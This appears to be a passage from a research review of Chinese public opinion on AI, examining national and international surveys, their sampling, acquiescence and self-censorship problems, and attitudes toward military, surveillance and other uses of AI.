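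Tang and colleagues suggest that villagers with little knowledge of AI rely on the state's direction and trust its technology strategy. This is plausible, but none of the ten questions they analyse measured trust in the government. Alternatively, people with less schooling may tend to agree with whatever statement they hear, which would make them more likely to say they expect replacement. That can't be the whole explanation, because people with little schooling were less likely than graduates to agree that everyone should adopt more AI.

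The pattern also describes groups and may not apply to many individuals. Among rural residents, 50.8% are very confident and 48.7% expect replacement. These shares total less than 100%, so it is possible that no villager belongs to both groups. The groups almost certainly overlap, but the size of the overlap is unknown. The comparisons also look at only one characteristic at a time. Villagers are on average older and less educated than townspeople, so age or schooling may explain part of the difference between town and countryside.

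The national totals are more useful for judging opinion on the pace of AI development. At least 17% of all respondents both expected AI to replace their job and wanted more AI in work and life. This group makes up at least two in five of those who expected replacement. Assuming that all of those who expected replacement support slower development would therefore be a guess, and probably often wrong.

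Tang and colleagues report that 69.4% of all respondents expect AI to change their work and life profoundly in the next three to five years, but give 64.9% for town residents and 65.7% for rural residents. These figures cannot all be right, because the national figure is an average of the other two and must lie between them. On other questions, town residents account for roughly two-thirds of the weighted sample, which would put the national figure at about 65.2%. But Gao and colleagues also give 69.4%, so the mistake may be in the town and rural figures.

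The error affects Tang and colleagues' argument that people expect more from AI's future than they have seen so far. They base it on 69.4% being higher than the 66.6% who think AI has already changed their lives, but 65.2% would be lower.

### Social class

The science literacy survey covers schooling and occupation but not which social class people place themselves in. *How social class influences attitudes towards artificial intelligence* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined this in five small studies. People who placed themselves in a higher class had more positive attitudes to AI. The researchers attribute the link to belief in social mobility. In their account, people who place themselves higher are more inclined to think that anyone can rise, and those who think so see AI as more of an opportunity.

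The effect is small. In one analysis of 326 people, each step up in class was associated with a 0.06-point increase in belief in mobility, and each point of that belief with a 0.30-point more positive attitude to AI. Each step up in class therefore corresponded to a 0.018-point more positive attitude through this belief. Class explained only about 2% of the variation in belief in mobility.

Collectivism, the tendency to put the group before the individual, made more difference. When the model included it, the effect of one extra point of belief in mobility on attitudes to AI was −0.73 + 0.20 × the person's collectivism score. At a collectivism score of 5, the effect is 0.27, so people who believe more in mobility tend to like AI more. At a score of 3, it is −0.13, so the link disappears or slightly reverses.

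These results seem to conflict with the science literacy survey, in which villagers were more confident, but the questions differ. Rural people may have great faith in China's AI industry and still doubt that AI will do much for them personally. Li and colleagues propose strengthening belief in social mobility to improve attitudes among poorer people. It is unclear whether this would change views on the pace of AI development, since people who expect AI to help them move up might want it sooner or might want time to prepare for it.

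### How opinion changed between 2019 and 2023

The 2024 survey was conducted only once, but the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences provides a comparison over time, with surveys of 4,000 people in July 2019 and 5,000 in July 2023. Yang and Zhang, who analyse these surveys, describe the respondents as mainly adult internet users, chosen by quota in 20 cities. The results therefore leave out rural residents and most people who are not online, many of whom are old.

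Yang and Zhang convert agreement with each statement into a score out of 100. An optimism score of 65 is an average strength of agreement and does not mean that 65% of people are optimists.

| Statement | Aged 18–35 | Over 35 | Graduates | Non-graduates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I am optimistic about AI | 76.5 → 64.8 | 74.3 → 64.6 | 75.8 → 65.9 | 75.6 → 64.1 |
| I worry about the harms of AI | 36.1 → 48.5 | 35.3 → 45.6 | 33.5 → 48.2 | 37.1 → 47.1 |
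| I am anxious that I can't keep up with technology | 42.2 → 48.2 | 46.6 → 54.7 | 38.6 → 47.5 | 46.7 → 52.2 |
| China's AI is among the world's leaders | 71.3 → 60.9 | 71.0 → 63.0 | 70.4 → 61.3 | 71.6 → 61.9 |

Between 2019 and 2023, optimism fell by about 11 points and worry about harm rose by about 12. The 2023 sample was younger, with 62.5% aged 18 to 35 compared with 49.4% in 2019, but this cannot account for the change, because both age groups moved in the same direction by similar amounts. Worry grew most among graduates, who were less worried than non-graduates in 2019 but slightly more worried in 2023.

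Yang and Zhang think optimism fell because the public became more rational as the novelty wore off, and because of news coverage of fraud, privacy and unemployment. In 2023, 49.4% of respondents had followed reports of criminals using AI for telephone and online fraud, more than had followed any other recent AI story. One victim, the head of a company in Fuzhou, lost 4.3 million yuan in ten minutes. Calling the fall in optimism "rational" seems a little generous without checking whether people's beliefs about AI had become more accurate, but greater familiarity with the harms is a reasonable explanation for part of the fall.

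The last row of the table shows that city residents became much less sure that China was among the world's leaders in AI, and agreed more than before that it could not match the United States. Some of the lost optimism may therefore be disappointment that China was behind, rather than a wish for slower development. People disappointed for that reason would presumably want AI to develop faster.

Worry about jobs was moderate in 2023, with a score of about 45, and somewhat higher among the young and the less educated. The age finding is compatible with the 2024 result, in which people in their sixties were the most likely to expect replacement, because the Academy's researchers asked urban internet users whether they worried about AI taking their job. A young office worker with thirty years of employment ahead of her has more reason to worry than a retired villager, even if the villager is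 more certain that machines will do the work.

### Since 2024

Hu, Ren and colleagues (2026) report on the 2025 round of the science literacy survey in *Structural Characteristics and Development Trends of Chinese Citizens’ Scientific Literacy*, and describe both awareness and acceptance of AI as increasing. The detailed figures in circulation are still from 2024, and Yan and Hu quoted them in *Guangming Daily* as late as December 2026.

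Those figures are quickly going out of date. Gao and colleagues cite an official count of 249 million users of generative AI in December 2024, a few months after the survey. Yan and Hu put the number at 602 million, or 42.8% of the population, by December 2025. Many people who gave an opinion on AI in 2024 had probably never used a chatbot but have done so since. The experience may have reassured them, or shown them for the first time that a machine could do part of their job.

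More people use AI, but most still know little about it. In November 2026 China's internet regulator published its first estimate of AI literacy, based on an online questionnaire. *最新全民人工智能素养发展情况* (CCTV News, 2026) reports that 47.46% of adults had at least basic AI literacy and 4.75% had advanced literacy. Any survey about the pace of AI development would therefore have to explain the term to many respondents before asking how fast development should go.

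### Trust and awareness of risk

*Beyond Risk Reduction* (2026) tests an assumption common among researchers, that trust leads people to accept a technology by making it seem less risky. If so, people who see large risks in AI should be the ones who want to hold it back. The paper uses a national household survey that the Academy's Institute of Sociology carried out between October 2024 and February 2025. Interviewers visited 314 urban and rural communities in all 31 provinces and obtained 10,294 valid responses from people aged 18 to 70.

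Respondents used scales from 1 to 7 to rate the benefits and risks of AI, their trust in automated technology, and how acceptable they found eleven uses of AI. The averages were 4.97 for benefits, 4.50 for risks and 4.58 for acceptance, all above the midpoint of 4. People tended to see both substantial benefits and substantial risks, much like the half of respondents in the science literacy survey who were "equally hopeful and worried."

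People who believed that automated systems mean well saw less risk in AI, while those with a generally trusting attitude to such systems saw slightly more risk, as well as more benefit. The paper calls this second pattern "vigilant trust", meaning that people who are open to the technology pay attention to it and so also notice what could go wrong.

People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more willing to accept it. The correlation between perceived risk and acceptance was 0.11 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.49 between perceived benefit and acceptance. Perceived risk accounted for only about 1% of the differences in acceptance, and this link with risk disappeared for the uses of AI that people had heard of least. It is safer to conclude that awareness of risk did little to reduce acceptance than that it increased acceptance.

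The main analysis left out everyone who answered "do not know" to key questions, which reduced the sample from 10,294 to 6,617. Of those who remained, 89.5% had at least a high school education, far more than in the adult population. The exclusion may have removed the people most likely to be uneasy about AI without being able to say why. The positive link between risk and acceptance could also come from respondents who tend to give high ratings to everything, whatever they think of AI.

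*Beyond Risk Reduction* proposes that people who believe the state keeps a technology under control may accept it despite the risks, as drivers sometimes go faster once they have seat belts. The analysis has no measure of confidence in regulators, so this is a conjecture. If it is correct, many Chinese respondents accept rapid development on the condition that someone supervises it, and a visible failure of regulation could change their minds quickly.

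All these surveys deal mainly with AI that people can already use or soon will. In *Public acceptance of artificial intelligence and its formation mechanisms*, Li Senlin and Zhang Le (2025) compared this "weak" AI, which handles particular tasks, with "strong" AI that would match human intelligence and "super" AI that would exceed it. They tested three influences on acceptance: a person's own attitude, the expectations of people around them, and whether they feel able to handle the technology.

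For weak AI, people's own attitudes, social expectations and sense of control all affected acceptance. For strong AI, their own attitudes no longer had a statistically significant effect, and for super AI, only the sense of control did. Trust in the products, the companies and the regulators helped to explain acceptance at every level, and people were more willing to accept even the most advanced systems if they thought them controllable. Whether people like their translation apps is therefore a poor guide to whether they want companies to build machines more intelligent than they are, and an even poorer guide to how soon they want them.

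## International polls, and whether Chinese answers can be taken at face value

China ranks at or near the top of most international comparisons of enthusiasm for AI, and many foreign readers get their idea of Chinese opinion from these rankings. In the three main polls that covered China in 2024 and 2025, large majorities of Chinese respondents trusted AI, expected it to save them time, or thought its benefits outweighed its risks. But none of the published results shows whether respondents wanted AI development to speed up or slow down. The respondents may also have been unrepresentative of the Chinese public, agreed too readily with survey statements, or kept some opinions to themselves.

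### What the pollsters asked

The largest of the three polls is a University of Melbourne survey, partly funded by the accounting firm KPMG. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, report the answers of 48,340 people in 47 countries, with just over 1,000 in each. They used online panels between November 2024 and January 2025 and matched the samples to official statistics on age, gender and region, though not fully in every country. In China, 69% thought the benefits of AI outweigh the risks, compared with 42% across all countries. Only Nigeria had a higher share (74%).

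The question began "For you personally", so it excluded AI's effects on other people. A nurse who finds AI useful at work could say that the benefits outweigh the risks and still fear for her brother's job in a call centre. The researchers randomly assigned each respondent to one of four subjects: AI in general, generative AI, AI that helps doctors, or AI that helps managers with hiring and promotion. The 69% is therefore an average across four different questions, each put to roughly 250 people in China, and it includes those who thought the benefits only "slightly" greater.

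In a summary for China under the same title, the University of Melbourne and KPMG (2025) also report that 68% were willing to trust AI and 92% accepted or approved of it. Only 10% thought the risks outweigh the benefits, which leaves about 21% who saw an even balance. Yet 67% were concerned about harmful outcomes, although this was the lowest share in any of the 47 countries, and 51% had experienced or observed such outcomes.

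The public relations firm Edelman found even more trust in AI among Chinese respondents than the Melbourne researchers did. Edelman's *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025) surveyed about 1,000 people online in each of five countries between 17 and 27 October 2025. In China 87% trusted AI, up 9 points from November 2023, compared with 67% in Brazil, 39% in Germany, 36% in Britain and 32% in the United States. In China 54% embraced the growing use of AI and 10% rejected it, compared with 17% and 49% in the United States.

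The third poll, by the research company Ipsos, surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in March and April 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of AI statistics, uses the results. Ipsos supplied the Chinese figures separately, and they may not appear in its own published report, so outsiders will find them harder to check. More than 80% of Chinese respondents expected AI to change daily life profoundly within three to five years, and 78% expected it to save them time, compared with 56% worldwide. The share who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose by 9 points between 2022 and 2025.

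| Poll | What the question measured | Result in China |
|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues, 2024–25 | Personal benefits compared with risks | 69% more benefits, 10% more risks |
| Gillespie and colleagues, 2024–25 | Whether safeguards are adequate | 69% yes, 14% no |
| Edelman, October 2025 | Trust in AI | 87% trust it |
| Edelman, October 2025 | Feelings about growing use | 54% embrace it, 10% reject it |
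| Ipsos, March–April 2025 | Whether AI will save the respondent time | 78% yes |

Two newer polls are easy to mistake for evidence about Chinese opinion. The first, published in June 2026 by the London consultancy Public First, surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and many of them thought China was leading the United States in AI. *China's AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows* (Chen, 2026) notes that Public First did not conduct the poll in China, so the results describe what foreigners think of Chinese AI.

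The World Values Survey, a long-running academic project, now asks whether AI is good or bad for humanity, a broader question than whether it benefits the respondent. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) analyses provisional answers from 40,960 people in 24 places, including Taiwan but not mainland China. Taiwan would be a poor substitute because, according to *Across Generations in the Tech Race* (Shan and Chua, 2025), young people on the mainland have more positive views of science and technology in general than young people in Taiwan, Hong Kong or the United States.

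### Trusting AI and wanting more of it

Trusting AI doesn't always mean being enthusiastic about its expansion. Edelman found that 87% of respondents trust AI and 54% embrace its growing use, so at least 33% of respondents, or 38% of those who trust AI, don't embrace its growth. Edelman's scoring can't explain much of the gap, because it counts the top four points of a nine-point scale as trust and the top two points of a five-point scale as embracing, which are similar fractions.

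Embracing the growing use of AI comes closer to the fast-development position than trust does, but it is still a proxy. "Growing" describes the current trend, which a respondent can embrace because it is gradual. Another respondent may want faster progress in medicine but reject the growing use of AI because her employer has started to monitor her typing. About 36% of Chinese respondents neither embraced nor rejected the growing use of AI. Some of them may hold the low-risk position, and others may have had no strong feelings.

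Gillespie and colleagues asked more directly about restraint, including whether there is too much regulation of AI. Only in India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates did a majority think so. Fewer than half of Chinese respondents therefore wanted less regulation, even though they were second only to Nigerians in seeing more benefits than risks, and 63% thought that AI needs regulation. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that China's optimists mostly want restraints on AI removed, although approving of regulation is not the same as wanting slower development.

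The AI Index also includes a poll by Ipsos and Google that asked people to choose either advancing science and medicine or protecting industries through regulation. The published chart covers 19 countries, but not China. The question would be a weak test even with a Chinese result, because few people want to oppose medical progress.

### Who answers online surveys in China

The Melbourne researchers and Edelman both matched their samples to the population on age, gender and region, but a sample can match on all three and still contain very few farmers. *Appendices for Knowing is Disturbing*, by Guo and Kostka, describes in unusual detail how this happens. For their study of emotions about digital surveillance and censorship, they hired the American company Qualtrics, which reached Chinese respondents through eight panels and advertising services. Most of the potential respondents were app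 users and gamers who saw an invitation in an advertisement or a pop-up. Those who completed the survey earned points, gift cards or virtual currency.

Guo and Kostka set quotas for age, gender and region, and compared the resulting 4,507 people with the population.

| Group | Online sample | Population |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 55 or over | 26% | 27% |
| Rural | 8% | 36% |
| Junior secondary schooling or less | 9% | 67% |
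| University-educated | 62% | 18% |
| Communist Party members | 25% | 7% |

The quotas worked for age, but the sample was still overwhelmingly urban and well educated, and 37% of respondents had experience overseas. The older people in such a sample are those who use apps and take surveys for rewards, so they probably differ from others their age. This may help explain why trust in AI hardly varies with age in Edelman's Chinese sample (88% of those under 35 and 86% of those aged 55 or over), while in Britain it falls from 59% to 18%.

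Edelman and KPMG may have used better panels than these, but if their samples had the same mix of education, the effect of having too few less educated people can be estimated. In the 2024 science literacy survey, support for wider adoption of AI was 12 points lower among people with primary schooling or less than among graduates. If the same gap separated people with junior secondary schooling or less from everyone else, correcting the mix would lower KPMG's 69% to about 62%. The gap would have to be about 33 points to push it below 50%. A shortage of less educated people could exaggerate the Chinese majority quite a lot, but it probably didn't create it. This calculation assumes that the less educated people who join panels resemble those who don't.

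In a related check across countries, Gillespie and colleagues controlled for age and education and found that people in emerging economies were still more positive about AI than people in advanced ones. This supports the view that the gap between countries is partly real, though the same caveat about panels applies.

Missing groups can also make the results too pessimistic. Rural people in the science literacy survey were more confident in China's AI than town residents, and Shan and Chua found that older Chinese people were more positive about science and technology than younger ones. A panel that underrepresents rural and older people could understate both national pride in AI and worry about jobs. Edelman's results by income suggest that understating worry about jobs is a serious problem. Among the poorest quarter of its Chinese respondents, 36% expected generative AI to leave people like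 them behind, compared with 21% of the richest quarter. Edelman defined these quarters by its own respondents' incomes, so the poorest quarter of an online panel may be much better off than the poorest quarter of China.

Panels also attract people who only want the reward. In Guo and Kostka's study, 6,002 people agreed to take part and fitted the quotas. The researchers removed 255 for failing an attention check and another 1,240 for finishing in under six minutes or for suspected fraud, about a quarter of the total. A pollster who checked less strictly would have kept many of these people's answers.

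### The habit of agreeing

Some respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they read, out of politeness or haste or because they have no firm view. Survey researchers call this acquiescence. It makes people look enthusiastic about AI if the statements praise it and anxious if they criticise it.

One of Edelman's results may be an example of this. Of the Chinese respondents who trusted AI, 85% agreed that generative AI "is being forced upon me whether I want it or not", compared with between 44% and 49% in the other four countries. About 74% of the whole Chinese sample both trusted AI and felt it was being forced on them.

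The respondents may have meant both answers. An accountant can trust the AI system at her office and resent that nobody asked her before installing it, and AI has spread through Chinese apps and workplaces very quickly. If they did mean both, the share who feel they have no choice may be the poll's most important figure for opinion on the pace of AI, because these people might well want it to arrive more slowly. But some respondents may simply have agreed with whatever statements they were shown, or the Chinese wording may have sounded milder, closer to "AI is everywhere now and I can't avoid it".

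The answers from employees in KPMG's Chinese sample are also hard to interpret. Of these employees, 87% said they had presented AI-generated work as their own, 75% said they had used AI inappropriately and 73% said they had made mistakes because of it. People who only wanted to make a good impression would hardly have given these answers. The employees were either being candid, which would make the rest of the survey more trustworthy, or agreeing too readily, which would make it less so.

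Acquiescence can't explain all of these results. Ipsos asked people whether AI products made them excited and whether they made them nervous. People who agreed with everything would have said yes to both, but Chinese respondents were among the most excited in the world and fewer than half said they were nervous. KPMG asked about benefits and risks on a scale from one to the other, with no statement to agree with, and 69% of Chinese respondents still said the benefits outweighed the risks.

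Edelman also asked people to choose between opposing statements, so a tendency to agree with any statement could not inflate the results. In this format, 61% of Chinese respondents said business leaders are fully honest with employees about job cuts and generative AI, and 39% said they are not. In the United States, 70% said they are not. Chinese respondents were still unusually positive, but a large minority were willing to criticise business leaders.

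### Translation

The Melbourne team had one translator put the survey into each language and another translate it back into English. This catches outright mistakes but can miss a word that has a broader meaning in Chinese than in English. For example, Zhou, Ng and Tse (2024) note in *The State of AI Safety in China* that the usual Chinese term for "AI safety" (人工智能安全) also means "AI security", which concerns protecting systems against attack.

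Translation could affect the finding that 69% of Chinese respondents think current safeguards are adequate. One of the four statements behind that figure was that the law helps to ensure that the use of AI is safe. The natural Chinese word for "safe" is 安全, which also means "secure", so one respondent might have thought of hackers and stolen data while another thought of an AI system that nobody can control. Translating the answer options back into English wouldn't reveal this ambiguity, because 安全 would simply become "safe" again.

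Pollsters also differ in how they handle people with no opinion. Flanders and Nungsari found that the classification of "don't know" answers could change one country's estimated share of people able to evaluate AI at all by as much as 32.4 points. In China, 13% of adults in the science literacy survey knew nothing about AI, so a poll that drops the undecided describes a different population from one that counts them.

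### Testing for self-censorship

Political scientists have spent years studying whether Chinese respondents tell pollsters the truth. They often use a list experiment, which lets people express an opinion without revealing it to anyone. An invented example shows how this method could measure support for slowing AI down.

The researcher randomly divides 2,000 people into two groups of 1,000. The first group sees four harmless statements, such as "I own a pet" and "I prefer trains to planes", and each person reports only how many apply to them, not which ones. The second group does the same with those four statements plus a fifth, "China should slow down the development of AI".

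Suppose the first group's average is 1.9 and the second's is 2.2. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, both should have about the same number of pet owners and train lovers, so the extra 0.3 must come from the fifth statement. Across 1,000 people that is 300 more statements, which means about 30% of the group want a slowdown. Neither the researcher nor the police can tell which people those are.

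The last step is to ask another 1,000 people directly whether they want a slowdown. If only 18% say yes, the 12-point difference is an estimate of the share of people who hide that opinion.

This privacy makes the estimate less precise. The direct answer of 18% has a margin of error of about 2.4 points. If the numbers people report have a standard deviation of 1, the margin on the 30% list estimate is 1.96 × √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000), or about 9 points. True concealment could therefore be anywhere from about 3 to 21 points. Reducing the margin on the list estimate to 3 points would take about 17,000 respondents. Researchers also need to choose the harmless statements carefully, because a person to whom all five statements apply has to report "5", which reveals that the sensitive one applies to her.

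Studies that used the method on political attitudes in China disagree. In *Self-censorship of regime support in authoritarian states*, Robinson and Tannenberg (2019) ran four list experiments in an online survey and found that support for the regime was about 25 percentage points lower than in answers to direct questions. In *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, Carter, Carter and Schick (2024) found that more than 90% of respondents supported the Communist Party when asked directly, compared with between 50% and 70% in list experiments. They think even these lower figures may be too high, because some people won't trust a list either.

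Nicholson and Huang (2023) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Making the List*. They argue that list experiments can give estimates that are too low for reasons unrelated to fear, and after allowing for this, they found little sign that people overstate their political trust. For instance, people may read a list of five statements less carefully than a list of four. If this makes one in ten people miss a statement that applies to them, true support of 90% will appear as 80%, and the missing 10 points will look like concealed opposition. Researchers can reduce the problem by lengthening the shorter list with a statement that applies to nobody, so that both lists are the same length.

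The dispute matters because careless reading distorts estimates of self-censorship in opposite directions for popular and unpopular opinions. It makes self-censorship about a popular government look larger than it is. In an experiment on slowing AI down, it would make self-censorship look smaller, because it would lower the estimate of how many people hold a view they may already be hiding.

### How far this applies to AI

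Criticising AI is much less dangerous than criticising the Party. Chinese newspapers report on AI fraud and job losses, and official documents call for both rapid development and safety, so respondents can express worry without opposing the Party. In March 2024, the state-backed news outlet The Paper found that 63% of its respondents agreed that the continued development of AI might lead to loss of control. In the 2023 survey, 33% supported a pause, which contradicts national policy fairly openly.

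Chinese respondents give gloomy answers on other sensitive subjects too. Edelman (2026) found that 56% of them expected the next generation to be better off, 13 points fewer than a year earlier. Rising living standards are central to the government's claim to rule well, so the figure would presumably have stayed high if respondents automatically gave the approved answer. Some may still have given that answer, so the true figure could be lower.

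Self-censorship probably affects some AI questions more than others. Asking whether current laws and safeguards are adequate is close to asking whether the government is doing its job, while asking whether AI saves time has little to do with politics. In the KPMG survey, 69% of Chinese respondents said current laws and safeguards were adequate, but only 49% were aware of any law, regulation or policy on AI. At least a fifth of the sample therefore called the rules adequate without knowing of any. These respondents may have been cautious about criticizing the government, or they may trust the state in general and assume it has dealt with the matter.

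The pollsters are cautious as well. Edelman asked people in the other four countries, but not in China, whether they trust government leaders to tell the truth about generative AI. It also didn't ask people in China about their political leanings. So readers can't check whether people there who trust the government are also more likely to trust AI, which would be one of the better clues to what the 87% means.

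If Chinese respondents overstated their trust in AI by 25 points, as much as Robinson and Tannenberg found for regime support, the true figure would be 62% instead of 87%. That would still be far above Germany's 39%, but slightly below Brazil's 67%. AI is a less sensitive subject, so the overstatement is probably smaller. Self-censorship alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap between China and the Western countries, but it could easily change China's rank among the more enthusiastic countries.

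Self-censorship could matter more for opinion on the pace of AI development, because supporters of a slowdown have the most reason to keep quiet. Nobody appears to have published a list experiment on the subject. Until someone does, a low figure for open support of a slowdown in China would be weaker evidence of low actual support than the same figure in a country where the government has no stake in the answer.

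Interviews can help show when people are holding back. In spring 2023 Guo and Kostka carried out 50 interviews about surveillance and censorship, which are more sensitive topics than AI. In four, the interviewees were guarded from the start, and the researchers took notes by hand instead of recording. They recorded the other 46, and some of those interviewees were openly critical even in front of a friend or spouse. But the researchers had found them through trusted contacts, an advantage that a poll doesn't have when it recruits people through pop-up advertisements in mobile games.

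### Has the evidence improved since 2024?

In a May 2024 report from Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, Zhou, Ng and Tse described the Chinese polls available then as "of limited quality". No poll had a fully representative sample, and those that asked about the most advanced AI systems were "not at all representative". The researchers concluded, with caveats on both points, that the public seemed to think that the benefits of AI outweigh the risks, and that advanced AI could cause human extinction but people could control the danger.

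Only one relevant new poll had turned up in the previous six months, the one by The Paper. More than two-thirds of its respondents were under 35. The question did not explain "loss of control", which could mean anything from a rogue machine to a flood of fake videos. Nobody asked the respondents how they would weigh that danger against the benefits.

Samples have improved a good deal since then. For both the 2024 science literacy survey and the Academy of Social Sciences' household survey, interviewers went to people's homes and reached villagers and older people whom online panels miss. The international polls have also become more useful, because KPMG and Edelman have published their question wording and Edelman has repeated its trust question. But both still survey about 1,000 people, too few to compare provinces, and they do it online, which is the wrong way to reach people with the least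 internet access.

The questions have improved much less. No results have been published from either household survey on how fast people think AI should develop. Chinese researchers can now put that question to a representative sample, and could add a list experiment to estimate how many people hide their real opinion. About 15,000 people answered the science literacy survey's AI questions, close to the 17,000 that a precise list experiment would need.

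## Which uses of AI people accept and which they want restricted

Evidence for the low-risk position has to come from questions about particular uses. Chinese respondents like street cameras much more than software that analyses what people do on their phones, and they rate a weapon that fires by itself below AI that plans evacuation routes. But researchers have mostly asked whether a use is appropriate, valuable or worth supporting, not whether it should be delayed. Those answers don't show whether people who dislike a use want it delayed, banned or just improved.

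### Ratings and choices

The simplest method is to show people a list of uses and ask them to score each one for risk, benefit and acceptability. Researchers can cover dozens of uses this way and see which ones people find both useful and safe. But respondents don't have to choose between uses, so an enthusiast can give them all top marks.

In a choice experiment, the researcher invents pairs of systems or policies, varies their features at random, and asks people which they prefer. People have to make trade-offs. For example, one hospital system might explain its diagnoses but share patients' records, while the other keeps the records private and explains nothing. After thousands of such choices, the researcher can compare how often people picked options with each feature. A feature that nobody cares about ends up at 50%, but respondents who click at random also pull every feature towards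 50%, so it is hard to tell indifference from carelessness.

### Military AI

The most detailed recent ratings from China are of military uses of AI. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports an Ipsos online panel survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including 1,000 in China, conducted between January and March 2026. Respondents rated six uses from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). Three uses involve lethal force and three do not, and within each set, each successive use gives AI more of the decision.

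| Use of AI | China | United States | Germany | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding supply routes in satellite images | 5.50 | 5.22 | 5.33 | 5.08 |
| Recommending safe evacuation routes | 5.47 | 5.15 | 5.10 | 4.94 |
| Steering drones that jam enemy communications | 5.52 | 4.99 | 4.91 | 4.71 |
| Identifying targets for future air strikes | 5.41 | 4.85 | 4.92 | 4.67 |
| Suggesting attacks during combat | 5.40 | 4.83 | 4.80 | 4.45 |
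| Destroying enemy units without human intervention | 4.98 | 4.31 | 4.15 | 3.89 |

The last use scored lowest in all nine countries. In China it scored 0.42 points below the next lowest, too large a gap to be chance with about 900 answers. The other five Chinese averages are within 0.12 points of each other, and respondents found AI that picks targets for air strikes about as appropriate as AI that plans evacuations. This doesn't fit the low-risk position very well, because an error in choosing a target can kill civilians, yet respondents rated AI clearly lower only when no human took part in the decision to kill.

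They also objected to such machines on principle. On average, they rated their agreement that machines should never decide about life and death without human control at 5.49 out of 7. Jungherr and colleagues publish averages, not the share of respondents who agreed, but at least about half must have agreed to produce that average, even if all of them gave a 7 and everyone else gave a neutral 4. By the same reasoning, at least a third must have rated the autonomous system as appropriate.

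The two groups may be different people, or some respondents may have given both answers. The scenario describes a defence system that destroys enemy units, and someone who objects to killer robots in general may make an exception for one that protects their own country. People's tendency to agree with survey statements could also have raised the 5.49, because all three statements about autonomous weapons criticised them.

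Views of AI in general predicted support for military AI better than anything else the researchers measured. Across the nine countries, each extra point in people's rating of AI's benefits to society, on a seven-point scale, was associated with 0.45 points more support, after allowing for attitudes to military force and other differences. Chinese respondents gave an average rating of 5.24 and British respondents 4.37. That difference would account for about half of the 0.78-point gap between the two countries in average support across the six uses. Much of the high Chinese support may therefore reflect general goodwill towards AI and little thought about its use in war.

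The Chinese averages may also be too high. The panel covered only internet users, and people who think the army should not use AI have good reason not to say so. For any given use, between 7% and 10% of the Chinese respondents gave no rating, compared with more than 20% in Britain, so the British averages leave out many more unsure people.

### Surveillance

Chinese respondents distinguish much more sharply between kinds of surveillance. *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) reports two online experiments run in March and April 2023, with 1,049 and 1,084 people recruited from separate Chinese panels. Most were young, with average ages of about 31 and 30. Participants rated four measures from 1 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support), with no neutral option.

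Support averaged about 3.35 for cameras in public places and 3.30 for cameras in residential compounds. Tracking people's location through their phones scored about 2.7, just above the middle of the scale. Collecting and analysing phone use, including WeChat conversations and Baidu searches, scored about 2.2, closer to "oppose" than to "support".

Before answering, all respondents read that digital technology helps to catch criminals and control epidemics. Some also read that the state uses it to monitor citizens' daily lives, others that the state uses it to suppress dissent, and others read both warnings. The examples of suppression came from state media. In one, officials used Covid health codes to stop people from withdrawing money from their banks. Compared with people who read only about the benefits, those who read both warnings scored public cameras about 0.12 points lower and location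 tracking 0.27 points lower. These effects are much smaller than the gap of more than a point between public cameras and phone analysis.

People who worried about their personal safety were more favourable than others to public cameras but less favourable to phone analysis. A single survey question about "surveillance" would have combined these opposite effects.

The experiments concern digital surveillance in general, not only AI, although cameras and phone analysis both increasingly depend on AI. They took place a few months after China abandoned its strict Covid controls, when many people had fresh memories of phone tracking, so opposition to tracking may have softened since.

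Most of this opposition is probably not about errors, which matters for the low-risk position. A program that read private messages with perfect accuracy would be more alarming than one that kept getting them wrong. Someone who ranked uses only by the harm mistakes would do could consider the accurate program safe, but these respondents would not.

### Medicine, driving, schools and companionship

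*Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) covered a far wider range of uses, with 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, but only 52 people in Germany and 60 in China responded. The researchers recruited through friends, colleagues and family, and most of the Chinese respondents were young women with degrees.

Each person rated 15 of the statements, chosen at random, for likelihood, personal risk, benefit and overall value. The researchers converted the six-point answers to a scale from −100 to +100, on which one step is worth 40 points. These are some of the Chinese averages:

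| In ten years, AI... | Risk | Benefit | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|
| is a conversation partner in elderly care | −33 | +38 | +62 |
| carries out medical diagnoses | −10 | +60 | +53 |
| drives cars independently | 0 | +39 | +46 |
| decides on medical treatments | +20 | +23 | +30 |
| decides who gets an important loan | −19 | +63 | +24 |
| teaches students | −7 | +41 | 0 |
| decides on hiring, promotion and dismissal | +17 | −8 | −21 |
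| supervises our private life | +40 | −37 | −25 |
| determines warfare | +37 | +22 | −33 |

Sixty people rated 15 statements each, so every figure is based on about 13 answers. If answers to each statement varied about as much as they did overall, the margin of error is roughly 28 points either way, even before allowing for the unusual sample. The respondents clearly preferred the use of AI for medical diagnosis to its use for supervising private life, but there are too few answers to tell whether they preferred it to self-driving cars or to AI that decides on treatment.

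Some of the other answers are hard to believe. The Chinese respondents gave AI that makes people lonely a positive value (+17) and AI that destroys humanity a nearly neutral one (−5). A few people may have misread the scale or rated how interesting they found an idea, which would be enough to distort an average of 13 answers.

The combined results are sturdier. The average value over all 71 statements was about +20 in China and −12 in Germany. Brauner and colleagues also calculated how risk and benefit together predict value. For the Chinese sample, with the scores expressed from −1 to +1, the result was approximately

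value = 0.10 − 0.46 × risk + 0.48 × benefit

Risk and benefit therefore counted about equally, while the German respondents gave benefit twice the weight of risk. For AI that determines warfare, the formula predicts about +4, but the actual value was −33. Respondents may have had an objection that neither risk nor benefit captures, perhaps the same one that lowered the rating of autonomous weapons. With so few answers, the gap could also be due to chance.

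These ratings are weak evidence of opinion on AI companionship and AI in schools. The Academy of Social Sciences' household survey is also inconclusive, because its average acceptance for eleven uses can't show which of them people would rather postpone.

### What people want from a system

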